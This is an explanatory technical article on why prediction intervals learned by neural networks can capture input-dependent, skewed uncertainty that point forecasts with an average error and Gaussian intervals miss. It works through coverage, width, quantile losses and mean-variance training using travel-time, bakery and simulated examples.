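# Why neural-network prediction intervals can capture uneven and skewed uncertainty that point forecasts and Gaussian intervals miss

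## Prediction intervals and the kinds of uncertainty they describe

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability, whereas a point forecast is a single number. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, give the example of a machine that will soon break down. A point forecast of "60 days" is not much use for scheduling the repair, since the machine could well fail earlier. With a prediction interval of "between 45 and 65 days from now, with 99% probability", the repair can be booked for before day 45. This interval extends 15 days below the point forecast but only 5 days above it, an asymmetry that "60 days, give or take 10" would hide.

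A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a computer tunes to fit a set of examples. Networks that predict quantities usually output a single number, called a point forecast. They can also be designed to output the centre and spread of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), or the two ends of an interval. Which of these is good enough depends on how the uncertainty is distributed.

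### One drive, several distributions

In *Travel Time Reliability on Freeways*, van Lint, Tu and van Zuylen used road sensors to estimate the driving time on a 6.5-kilometre stretch of the A20 motorway in Rotterdam for every quarter of an hour between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. throughout 2002. Without congestion, the drive takes about 4 minutes. On Saturdays the road was clear in about three-quarters of cases, but in 5% of cases the drive took roughly three times as long as normal.

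Suppose a forecaster predicts driving time on the A20 from only the day of the week and the time of day. The day and time are the input, x, and the driving time is the outcome, Y. Even for a fixed x, such as 5 p.m. on a Friday, Y varies from week to week. The distribution of Y for a given x is called the conditional distribution, and here it changes considerably over the day. It is narrow and roughly symmetric when traffic flows freely, and wide in heavy congestion. Just before and after the usual rush hour it is skewed, because the road is clear on most days, but on a few the jam has already formed or has not yet ended.

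Van Lint and colleagues measure the skew of travel times with the ratio (T90 − T50) / (T50 − T10), where T10, T50 and T90 are the travel times that 10%, 50% and 90% of days stay below. A ratio of 1 means that T90 is as far above the median as T10 is below it. The ratio is about 1 in free flow and reaches 10 to 15 when jams form or clear. In severe congestion it drops well below 1, because most days are slow and a few are quick.

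Outcomes are heteroscedastic when their spread changes with the input. In *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) give the example of electricity demand, which is easy to predict at full peak and off-peak but may vary a lot from day to day in the hours of transition.

A distribution is skewed when one of its tails is longer than the other. The Saturday drives are skewed towards long times. A trip can easily take eight minutes more than usual, but a driver would have to average 130 kilometres an hour to save even one minute. In *Travel time unreliability on freeways*, van Lint, van Zuylen and Tu (2008) found that in some peak periods on a busy Dutch motorway, the unluckiest 5% of drivers, those in the long tail, incur almost five times as much delay as the luckiest half.

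A multimodal distribution has more than one peak. Travel times on city streets often have this shape, which *Arriving on time* (2013) attributes largely to traffic lights and other obstacles that stop some cars and not others. Suppose half the cars catch a green light and cover a block in 40 seconds, while the other half catch a red and take 90. The average is 65 seconds, a time that almost no car takes.

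Skew and multiple peaks describe the shape of the distribution at a single input, while heteroscedasticity describes how its spread differs between inputs. All three can occur together, and on the A20 the distribution is skewed at some times of day and not at others. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026), most existing work on travel times fits one distribution to a pooled sample, which ignores the time of day.

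### Confidence intervals, data noise and model uncertainty

A prediction interval gives a range for a future value, such as next Friday's driving time at 5 p.m., which is still random at the time of the forecast. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average driving time at 5 p.m. on Fridays. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) makes this distinction, though some textbooks call both confidence intervals.

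A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Suppose driving times at a given hour follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and we have recorded 100 drives. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±0.6 minutes, while the 95% prediction interval for the next drive is about ±5.9 minutes. With 10,000 recorded drives, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.06 minutes, but the prediction interval stays at about ±5.9 because knowing the average more precisely doesn't reduce the variation between drives.

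Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, shows where the two come from by splitting the error of a network's forecast. Write f(x) for the true average outcome at x and f̂(x) for the network's estimate of it. Then

Y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + ε

where ε is the amount by which this particular outcome departs from the average. A confidence interval deals only with the bracket. A prediction interval has to deal with the whole right-hand side, which is why it always encloses the confidence interval.

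The bracketed term is model uncertainty (also called "epistemic"), the doubt about the fitted model itself. The term ε is data noise (also called "aleatoric" or "aleatory"), the spread that remains for a known input. If the two are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

Model uncertainty and data noise have different remedies. Model uncertainty is high where there are few training examples near x, and it shrinks as more are added. Van Lint and colleagues left the month out of the inputs to a small network trained on the A20 data because each combination of month, weekday and quarter-hour had only four or five measurements. More examples of the same kind do not reduce data noise, but better inputs can. Kabir and colleagues point out that adding the current temperature may make a forecast less uncertain. What counts as noise therefore depends on the information available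 to the forecaster. A crash that closes a lane is noise for a network given only the time and date, but it would be an ordinary input for one with access to incident reports.

A network that learns the conditional distribution perfectly captures only the noise in the data. Researchers usually estimate model uncertainty separately, often by training several networks (an ensemble) and measuring how much they disagree.

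### Coverage and width

The prediction interval for input x is [L(x), U(x)]. Its nominal level, 1−α, is the intended probability that it contains the outcome, so α = 0.1 means a 90% interval. Coverage is how often the interval actually contains the outcome, and it can be measured in more than one way.

Marginal coverage is the probability that Y falls between L(X) and U(X) when both the input and the outcome are drawn at random from the population. Conditional coverage is the same probability for one given input, X = x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who uses intervals with 95% marginal coverage to tell each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the population, the intervals could be wrong for every one of them and still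 have 95% marginal coverage, as long as they are right for everyone else.

Less drastic failures are easier to overlook. Suppose a forecaster gives every driver on a road the same 90% interval, 3 to 8 minutes. Of 200 trips, half take place at quiet midday hours and half in the Friday rush. The interval covers all 100 midday trips but only 80 of the Friday trips, so its overall coverage is 90%, exactly the nominal level. Yet 20% of Friday trips fall outside the interval, twice the stated rate, and midday drivers get a wider interval than necessary.

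*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits prediction intervals for the course of Alzheimer's disease in real patients. Marginal coverage held at the nominal level throughout, but the intervals from a standard recipe covered the highest-risk subgroup too rarely in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and level. At a 90% target, coverage was 83% among the more severely ill patients, those who scored above 4 on a standard dementia scale. In simulations in *pintervals* (2026), which presents a software package for making such intervals, several common methods also came close to the target overall but missed it within individual regions by much more than methods that take the groups into account.

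Coverage alone also doesn't show that an interval is useful, since "between zero minutes and a week" covers every trip. It is usually paired with mean width, the average of U(x) − L(x) over the inputs. Papers on neural networks tend to report the two, measured on test data, as prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) and mean prediction interval width (MPIW). A forecaster wants the narrowest intervals that still reach the nominal coverage level.

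### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

For a single input and level, there are many correct intervals. A 90% interval leaves out 10% of the probability (α = 0.1), which can come from the top, the bottom, or both. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) describe the common choices in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*. The equal-tailed interval leaves out α/2 on each side, so at 90% it runs from the 5% quantile (the value below which 5% of the distribution lies) to the 95% quantile. The shortest interval is the narrowest single range that contains probability 1−α, however the remainder is divided between the two sides.

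The equal-tailed and shortest intervals are identical for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but they generally differ for a skewed one. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, for example, short delays are the most likely and longer ones become steadily rarer. The equal-tailed 90% interval then runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes, while the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23.0 minutes and is more than six minutes narrower. The equal-tailed interval also leaves out the delays closest to zero, even though they are the most likely.

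Neither choice is wrong, but anyone comparing the widths of two methods' intervals should know which interval each method estimates. For a neural network, that depends on the loss.

### Why the loss decides what an output means

The loss is the formula that scores each output against the actual outcome during training, with lower scores better. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, so the loss determines what the output represents. Given enough data and flexibility, the output at x approaches whatever number has the lowest expected loss under the conditional distribution at x. If five drives at the same hour took 4, 4, 4, 4 and 12 minutes, squared error is lowest at their mean, 5.6 minutes, and absolute error is lowest at their median, 4. Two networks trained on the same data with these different losses could therefore give different answers, both correct. *Making and Evaluating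 Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows how misleading it is to ignore the loss when comparing forecasts. In its simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who forecast the true conditional mean every day scored 0.97 on absolute error, while a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day scored slightly better, at 0.96. Kabir and colleagues describe a point forecast as the most probable value, which is not quite right for the usual squared-error training. *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) explains that such training makes the outputs approximate conditional averages, and none of the five drives above took the average time. The same reasoning applies to intervals, because a network's two outputs are lower and upper bounds only if it was trained with a loss that makes them so.

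### The argument for learning the bounds

Kabir and colleagues argue that a network should learn the bounds directly. Their case comes down to three premises.

1. An average error, such as the root mean squared error of a point forecast, is one number for all inputs, so it cannot show uncertainty that varies with the input.
2. A Gaussian interval has the wrong shape when the outcomes are log-normal, skewed or multimodal.
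3. A network trained on the bounds themselves can fit both the width and the shape of the uncertainty, with no assumption about the distribution.

Almost by definition, an average error cannot show how uncertainty varies from one input to another. This limitation does not apply to a network that outputs a separate standard deviation for each input, so the argument against Gaussian intervals also depends on their symmetric shape, which cannot represent skewed uncertainty.

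The usual 90% Gaussian interval is the mean plus or minus 1.64 standard deviations, so it is always symmetric about the mean, but many real outcomes are not. *Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas* (2015) plots travel times on a road segment in St. Petersburg that resemble a log-normal distribution. Such a distribution has a long tail of high values, and the logarithms of its values follow a bell curve. For the exponential delays above, the mean and the standard deviation are both 10 minutes, so the Gaussian interval runs from −6.4 to 26.4 minutes. More than six minutes of it lie below zero, where no delay can fall. Kabir and colleagues say that such intervals fail to keep "a narrow width and the required coverage simultaneously". In this example, the interval covers about 93% of delays but is 33 minutes wide, while the shortest 90% interval is 23 minutes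 wide. The excess width would be smaller with milder skew, so the strength of this argument against Gaussian intervals depends on how far the outcomes are from a bell curve.

A network with two free outputs can learn the right interval, because the outputs can sit at any distance from each other and off-centre by any amount, but a given network is not guaranteed to learn it. Kabir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training with the original loss of this type failed to converge about once in twelve runs. They raised the convergence rate to 99.8%, but they also report that some networks trained with the original loss reached the right coverage on validation data and then fell slightly short on test data. The coverage they measure is also marginal, so a network that reaches 90% on test data may, like the forecaster with the 3-to-8-minute interval, have 100% coverage at midday and 80%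 on Fridays.

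## What a point forecast with an average error leaves out

A point forecast usually comes with one measure of its typical error, most commonly the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error on test data. Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, economics and meteorology and found that squared error was the most popular way to judge a forecast. The algebra of squared error supports the first premise of Kabir and colleagues, though a forecaster has more ways around the problem than they discuss.

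### Why squared error yields only the mean

Take a single input x, where f(x) is again the true average outcome. Write σ²(x) for the variance of the outcomes around that average, and a for the number that the network outputs. As in Heskes's split, the error Y − a is the sum of the noise, Y − f(x), and the network's own error, f(x) − a. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Over many outcomes at x, the product averages to zero, because f(x) − a is fixed and Y − f(x) is zero on average. What remains is

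E[(Y − a)² | x] = σ²(x) + [a − f(x)]²

where E[… | x] means the average over outcomes at x. For the earlier drives of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 12 minutes, with their mean of 5.6, the variance is 10.24. An output of 4 lies 1.6 from the mean, so its expected squared error is 10.24 + 2.56 = 12.8. An output of 5.6 brings this down to 10.24, and no output can bring it any lower.

Training can change a but not σ²(x). The slope of the expected loss with respect to a is 2[a − f(x)], which does not contain the variance. For the same gap between a and f(x), the network therefore receives the same average correction whether the variance at that input is low or high. Noise makes individual training steps more erratic, but the network's output does not measure it.

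Bishop makes the same split for a whole data set. The loss becomes the average of σ²(x) over all inputs, plus the average squared distance between the network's output and f(x). If the network learns f(x) perfectly, the second term is zero and the mean squared error equals the average variance. The forecaster then gets a centre that changes with the input, but only one variance for all inputs. Bishop adds that training on squared error does not assume Gaussian noise, but can't be used to distinguish it from any other noise with the same mean and overall variance. Real networks don't learn f(x) perfectly, so their RMSE also includes some model error.

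### A quiet group and a noisy group

Suppose that outcomes follow a Gaussian distribution around the mean, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs (the quiet group) and 4 for the other half (the noisy group). A network that has learned the means perfectly has a mean squared error of (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 and an RMSE of 2.92, which overstates the spread in the quiet group and understates it in the noisy one. The RMSE would be the same if the standard deviation were 2.92 everywhere, so a reader can't tell from the RMSE alone that the two groups differ.

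The usual 90% band is the forecast plus or minus 1.645 times the RMSE, which here is ±4.80. That is 4.8 standard deviations for the quiet group but only 1.2 for the noisy group. Overall coverage is 88.5%, slightly below the target, because a mixture of these two Gaussians is not Gaussian. Widening the band to ±5.13 raises overall coverage to 90%, because the band then covers 80% of the noisy outcomes and practically all of the quiet ones.

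| Band | Average width | Coverage, quiet group | Coverage, noisy group | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.645 × RMSE | 9.59 | almost 100% | 77% | 88.5% |
| Constant, widened to reach 90% | 10.25 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Fitted to each group | 8.22 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Like the 3-to-8-minute interval for every driver, the widened band reaches its target coverage only on average, and it is about three times as wide as necessary for the quiet group. Bands fitted separately to the quiet and noisy groups are 3.29 and 13.16 wide. Their average width is a fifth less than the widened band's, and it could fall further if the forecaster covered the quiet group more often than the noisy one.

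In *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) trained networks to reproduce six quantities that a weather model computes inside clouds, such as how fast droplets merge into raindrops. They used errors on held-out data to set a band of constant width around each point forecast. For droplet merging, this band covered 89.98% of test cases overall, but almost 100% of the small rates and far fewer than 90% of the large ones.

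Simm and colleagues sorted the cases by the true rate, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance, so this is not quite a test of conditional coverage. Even ideal intervals would tend to miss more often among extreme outcomes. But a network with learned bounds covered about 90% at every size of rate on the same task, so the constant width is probably the main cause. Average width would not have revealed the problem, because the constant-width method gave the narrowest intervals on average for all six quantities.

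### The side on which large errors fall

A band of plus or minus some multiple of the RMSE is equally wide on both sides of the forecast. Suppose five drives on a motorway took 14, 14, 14, 14 and 22 minutes, while five on a back road took 17.2, 17.2, 17.2, 17.2 and 9.2. Both roads have a mean of 15.6 minutes and an RMSE of 3.2, so a forecast giving only those two numbers would be the same for both. Yet a driver who allows 20 minutes would be late on one of the five motorway drives and on none of the back-road drives.

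Squaring the errors discards their signs. A forecaster can do somewhat better by keeping the signs and running the band from the 5% quantile of the signed errors to the 95% quantile. The band would then extend further on the side where large errors are more common, but it would be lopsided in the same way for every input. If the motorway and the back road contribute equally to the data, their pooled errors are symmetric, and so is the band. The skew also reverses on the A20 between the edges of the rush hour and the worst congestion.

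### Predicting the size of the error

A forecaster with a good point forecast can use the same data to train a second model that predicts how large the error will be for each input, instead of relying on one average error. After training a network to forecast the outcome, the forecaster computes the network's error on each example and trains this residual-size model to predict the squared error from the input.

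A model trained with squared error learns the average of its target, which is why the original network learns only the mean. If the target is instead the squared residual, [Y − f(x)]², that average is the variance, σ²(x). In the two-group example, the residual-size model would output 1 for quiet inputs and 16 for noisy ones. Their square roots, 1 and 4, are the standard deviations that give the fitted bands in the table.

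The errors are measured from an estimated mean instead of the true one, which could make the variance estimate less accurate. *Local Polynomial Variance-Function Estimation* shows that a method that smooths the squared errors across nearby inputs can, after a correction for bias, estimate the variance as accurately in large samples as if the true mean were known. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) uses neural networks for both the mean and the variance. The model of residual size can also be of another type, such as the decision-tree model in *Distribution-free inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie loss* (2025). A mean-variance network learns the mean and the variance together in one step.

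*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) shows the benefit of the extra model in a simulation. The 1,000 simulated points follow a sine curve, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation grows from 0 at the left end to about 1 at the right. A 90% band with a constant width of 1.247 covered 89.7% of new points overall, but it covered too many on the left and too few on the right. When a model of the absolute errors was used to scale the band's width, the average width fell to 1.105 and coverage stayed close to 90% along the whole curve.

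The gain may be smaller for neural networks, because a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. Its training errors are then close to zero everywhere, so a model trained to predict their size has little to learn from. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, call this the method's more fundamental weakness. They also note that when the noise is even, the scaled band tends to be wider than a constant one, presumably because the estimated spread adds its own variability.

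Romano and colleagues compared the options on eleven standard data sets, using held-out data to bring each kind of interval to about 90% coverage. With neural networks, the average width was 2.16 for a constant band, 1.81 for a band scaled by a residual-size model and 1.40 for learned quantiles. Modelling the size of the errors therefore narrowed the intervals a little under half as much as learning quantiles did. The scaled band's result depends partly on a constant of 1 that Romano and colleagues added to every predicted error size, which equals the average magnitude of the rescaled outcomes. They report that adding it improved the scaled bands considerably, but it also makes the widths vary less from input to input.

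Part of the remaining gap may come from the intervals' shape. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) notes that intervals scaled in this way change width with the input but remain symmetric around the forecast. Kabir and colleagues are right about a point forecast with one average error. Adding a model of residual size therefore addresses their objection about width but not their objection about skew.

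### When the mean is enough

Some decisions do not depend on the spread. Suppose a wind farm must promise tomorrow's output and pays a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between promised and delivered output. If the farm promises a, its expected penalty is proportional to σ²(x) + [a − f(x)]², the same expression as before. The best promise is the mean, f(x), whether the day will be steady or gusty. A prediction interval would help the farm budget for penalties, but it would not change the promise.

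This defence of the point forecast depends on the promise being the farm's only decision. If the farm could also rent a battery for the day, the battery's value would depend on σ²(x), and the mean would no longer be enough. The defence also assumes quadratic costs, which are a special case. Pinson and Hagedorn (2012), in *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, point out that in a large class of decision problems, the best decision relates directly to a quantile of the conditional distribution. They mention wind energy trading as one field where good decisions require probabilistic forecasts.

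### Ordering stock

The textbook case is ordering goods that don't keep, which economists call the newsvendor problem. Suppose a bakery makes a loaf for $2, sells it for $5, and sells any leftover loaf as animal feed for $1. The bakery loses $3 in profit for each loaf it is short and $1 for each loaf left over. *Deep Generative Demand Learning for Newsvendor and Pricing* (2024) defines the cost of each missing unit, c_u, as the price minus the production cost, and the cost of each leftover unit, c_o, as the production cost minus the salvage value.

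How many loaves should the bakery make? Suppose it plans to make q loaves and considers one more. If demand D exceeds q, the extra loaf earns c_u, and otherwise it loses c_o. Adding it pays as long as

c_u × P(D > q) > c_o × P(D ≤ q)

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. They are equal when

P(D ≤ q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

For the bakery this is 3/4, so the best number of loaves is the 75% quantile of demand. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the formula gives 1/2, so the best number is the median.

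Now suppose demand averages 200 loaves on both weekdays and market days, which are equally common, but has a standard deviation of 10 on weekdays and 40 on market days. The 75% quantile of a Gaussian lies 0.67 standard deviations above its mean, so the bakery should make 207 loaves on a weekday and 227 on a market day. If it makes 200 every day, it loses about $40 a day to shortages and leftovers. If it adds a safety margin based on the RMSE, which is 29 loaves, it makes 220 every day and loses about $36. Using the right quantile for each kind of day reduces the loss to about $32, so the RMSE margin achieves only about half the possible saving.

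A network can learn these quantities without first estimating the spread. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) treats the task as quantile regression with a neural network, using a training loss with different penalties for ordering too little and too much. For the bakery, the penalties are $3 for each missing loaf and $1 for each leftover. The network still outputs a single number, but that number depends on the spread as well as the mean.

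When a shop sells out, the training data don't show how many more customers would have come. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) shows that the ordinary quantile loss then gives biased estimates, even with unlimited data, and proposes a replacement that uses the recorded sales and order quantities.

A point forecast can therefore respond to heteroscedastic uncertainty if it is a quantile, so Kabir and colleagues' first premise applies only to forecasts of the mean with one average error. However, each quantile is best for only one ratio of costs. If the farmer stops buying leftover loaves, each one costs the bakery $2 instead of $1, and the best quantile drops from 75% to 60%, which a network trained for the 75% quantile cannot supply. The bakery also cannot tell the spread of demand from the forecast. It should make 227 loaves both on a market day with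 an average demand of 200 and on a steady weekday with an average demand of 220, so it needs at least one more number to tell those days apart.

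## Gaussian intervals with a learned width

Gaussian intervals have the same width for every input only if the forecaster uses a single standard deviation. If a network outputs a standard deviation for each input, any remaining fault must come from the interval's shape or the training.

### The mean-variance network

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend introduced the mean-variance network, which adds a second output to an ordinary regression network. The first output, m, estimates the mean at input x, and the second, v, estimates the variance. An exponential function keeps v positive.

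The training loss is the negative log-likelihood. The likelihood is the height of the predicted bell curve at the actual outcome, so it is high when the curve puts much of its probability near what happened. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign so that lower is better, and dropping a constant gives

loss = ½ ln v + (Y − m)² / (2v)

A larger v reduces the penalty for missing the outcome but increases the first term. If v is constant, only the squared error matters, and the network learns the mean as usual.

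With v free, the best outputs are the true mean and variance, whatever the shape of the noise. To see why, average the loss over all outcomes at one input, where the true mean is f and the true variance is σ². The expected squared error is σ² + (m − f)², as before, so the expected loss is

½ ln v + [σ² + (m − f)²] / (2v)

For any v, this is lowest at m = f. Its slope with respect to v is then (v − σ²) / (2v²), which is negative when v is below σ² and positive when v is above it, so the minimum is at v = σ². This argument requires a finite variance but not a Gaussian distribution. For the drives of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 12 minutes, the best outputs are m = 5.6 and v = 10.24, even though the drives don't resemble a Gaussian sample.

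If m is wrong, the best v is σ² + (m − f)². If the network's mean output is stuck at 4 for these drives, the best variance is 12.8. Nix and Weigend point out that their error bars therefore include both the model's errors and the noise.

They tested the network on simulated data with Gaussian noise, using 1,000 training examples and 100,000 new ones. Of the new outcomes, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of an exact Gaussian. On measurements of a laser's intensity, whose errors were not Gaussian, only 63.1% and 88.0% did. Overfitting may explain part of that shortfall, since two standard deviations covered 94.9% of the training examples.

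### From two correct numbers to a wrong interval

The usual 90% interval, m ± 1.645√v, assumes a bell curve, so it can fail even when m and v are exactly right.

A log-normal outcome whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a median of 1, a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16. For this outcome, a perfectly trained mean-variance network gives the Gaussian interval in the first row below.

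| 90% interval | Bounds | Width | Coverage | Missed below | Missed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.91 to 5.20 | 7.11 | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Equal-tailed | 0.19 to 5.18 | 4.99 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Shortest | 0.04 to 3.61 | 3.58 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.95% |

The Gaussian interval is twice as wide as the shortest one, and more than a quarter of it lies below zero, where no outcome can fall. All the outcomes it misses are above its upper bound. That bound happens to be almost the same as the equal-tailed interval's, so the two intervals differ almost entirely at the lower end. A forecaster can cut the Gaussian interval off at zero without losing coverage, but the remaining width of 5.20 is still 45% greater than that of the shortest interval.

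Whether the Gaussian interval covers too many or too few outcomes also depends on the nominal level. At 50%, the interval runs from 0.19 to 3.11 and covers 82% of outcomes. At 99%, it runs from −3.92 to 7.22 and covers 97.6%, so it misses more than twice as often as it should. Rare large outcomes inflate the standard deviation, so the interval is too wide for typical outcomes, but its upper end still falls short of the far tail. Coverage matches the nominal level at just below 97%. A forecaster who checked only the 95% interval would find 96.2% coverage and might conclude that the Gaussian shape was nearly right.

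With milder skew, the waste is much smaller. The next table varies the standard deviation of the outcome's logarithm, which controls the skew.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Coverage of the 90% Gaussian interval | Gaussian width | Shortest width | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.5% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 1.99 | 1.64 | 21% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 7.11 | 3.58 | 99% |
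| 1.5 | 97.3% | 29.52 | 6.84 | 332% |

Much of the excess at 90% comes from the multiplier, 1.645, rather than from symmetry. In the standard log-normal example, the mean plus or minus 0.90 standard deviations gives an interval from −0.30 to 3.60, which covers exactly 90% and is only 9% wider than the shortest interval with that coverage. A forecaster could find that multiplier from held-out data if the outcome distribution had the same shape at every input. But if half the inputs had Gaussian outcomes and the other half had log-normal ones, the right multipliers would be 1.645 and 0.90, and no single multiplier would give 90% coverage in both halves.

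### Limits on the loss of coverage

Chebyshev's inequality limits how far coverage can fall. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. With k = 1.645, that is 37%, so a nominal 90% Gaussian interval covers at least 63% of outcomes. For a distribution with a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the maximum probability outside the interval to 4/(9k²) when k is above about 1.63.

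| Nominal level | Lowest coverage guaranteed for any shape | Lowest coverage guaranteed for a single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| 95% | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 84.9% | 93.3% |

An interval extending 2.11 standard deviations either side of the mean, instead of 1.645, covers at least 90% of any single-peaked distribution. These guarantees are for conditional coverage, because they apply at each input separately, but they hold only where the network's mean and variance are correct. They also don't limit how much wider than necessary the interval can be. For single-peaked outcomes at the usual levels, the Gaussian shape may therefore add excess width more than it reduces coverage.

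### Normal and exponential noise

Pearce and colleagues compared a mean-variance network with networks trained to predict the interval's bounds directly. They simulated outcomes around a shallow sine curve for x between −2 and 2, with noise whose standard deviation was 0.2x². The noise was normal in one version and exponential, with a long upper tail, in the other. Each network was trained on 200 points with a target coverage of 95%. The table gives averages over ten runs with gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

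| Network | Coverage, normal noise | Width, normal noise | Coverage, exponential noise | Width, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | 91% | 1.11 | 93% | 1.07 |
| Bounds trained with Pearce and colleagues' loss | 91% | 0.97 | 91% | 0.84 |
| Bounds trained with an older loss | 90% | 1.16 | 91% | 0.80 |

Under exponential noise, the mean-variance network's intervals were 27% to 34% wider than those of the other two networks. The other two networks' intervals narrowed when the noise changed from normal to exponential, while the mean-variance network's intervals stayed about the same width.

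This roughly matches a direct calculation. Both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation at each x, 0.267 on average, so a perfect mean-variance network would give an average width of 3.92 × 0.267 = 1.05 in both cases. For exponential noise, the shortest 95% interval is 3.00 standard deviations wide, or 0.80 on average, so the Gaussian interval should be about 31% wider than necessary.

The experiment is weaker evidence than this close match suggests. Every network fell short of 95% coverage, and the mean-variance network came closest under exponential noise, so some of its extra width went towards extra coverage. Pearce and colleagues also trained the networks with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate weights instead of following the slope of the loss. Under exponential noise, the mean-variance network then had a width of 0.99 and 95% coverage, against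 0.98 and 93% for bounds trained with their own loss, so learning the bounds had almost no advantage. On ten benchmark data sets, ensembles trained on the bounds gave intervals about a tenth narrower on average.

### When likelihood training leaves the mean wrong

So far we have assumed that the mean-variance network's outputs are correct, or nearly so. In practice, likelihood training can stop well short of the correct mean. For a single training example, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean m is (m − Y)/v, where v is the predicted variance. Likelihood training therefore divides the correction to the mean by v, while squared-error training makes the correction proportional to the error alone.

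That division helps when the variance is real noise, because outcomes in noisy regions then distort the predicted mean less elsewhere. In Nix and Weigend's simulation, likelihood training reduced the mean squared error on new data from 0.593 to 0.570 of the outcomes' variance. Predicting the true mean exactly would have given 0.563, so likelihood training achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement.

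Early in training, however, a large error may come from a part of the curve that the network has not yet learned. The loss treats such errors like noise. The predicted variance rises, which weakens the corrections to the mean, so the error remains. Nix and Weigend warned of this in 1994, and *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) analysed it in detail.

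Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network reached the best fit within 100,000 updates when trained on squared error, but after 10 million updates of likelihood training it still missed part of the curve and predicted a large variance there.

Suppose a network's errors are about 0.01 on one stretch of the curve and 0.3 on another, and its predicted variances match them at 0.0001 and 0.09. Under likelihood training, the typical correction to the mean is then 0.01/0.0001 = 100 on the well-fitted stretch and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 on the badly fitted one. The correction is 30 times stronger where the fit is already good, the reverse of the ratio under squared-error training.

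When Seitzer and colleagues used likelihood training to predict how an object slides, some examples had almost no effect on training because the model assigned them high uncertainty. Those examples captured the non-trivial physical interactions, so they were the most important to predict correctly. The resulting intervals may still have good coverage, because the inflated variance covers the errors, but they are much wider than the noise requires.

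### Remedies for likelihood training

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by v^β, treating this factor as a constant when they compute the slope, so the correction to the mean becomes the error divided by v^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary likelihood training, and setting β = 1 gives the same corrections to the mean as squared-error training. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which makes the corrections equally strong on both stretches of the curve in the example above.

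On a benchmark of building energy use, β = 0.5 halved the RMSE from 2.25 to 1.12. Squared-error training still did better, at 0.92, and it was the best method or statistically tied with the best on all twelve benchmarks. On a small yacht data set, β = 0.5 raised the RMSE from 1.22 to 2.35, and even β = 1 gave 2.08, compared with 0.78 for squared error. The yacht results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that dividing by the variance is not the only reason the predicted mean can be poor.

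*CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric prediction, uses this method and two other remedies as baselines. One, called "faithful" training, prevents the variance loss from affecting the mean or the layers that the two outputs share. The other has the network output two different parameters of the Gaussian, from which the forecaster calculates the mean and variance.

Some methods learn the mean before the variance. Nix and Weigend split the data in half and train the mean on one half with squared error. They then freeze the mean and train the variance output on the squared errors in the other half. Finally, they train all the weights together. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) likewise trains the mean first, assuming a constant variance, and then trains a variance network.

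### Recent evidence on training

The problem still occurs in some recent work. *Tactile Reconstruction of Contact Task Frames and Forces for Hybrid Force/Motion Control* (2026) trains a network to interpret images from a robot's touch sensor. Training converged reliably with one variance for all inputs but not with a separate variance for each, so the network starts with a single variance. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses the same weakening of corrections in data where some outcome values are rare.

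Other work finds that learning the variance improves the point forecast. *Halo* (2026) reports this for time series, using a form of the likelihood loss. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of particle-physics networks, the ordinary likelihood loss predicted more accurately than squared error on noise-free data. The remedy that changes the Gaussian's parameters was the least accurate of the three.

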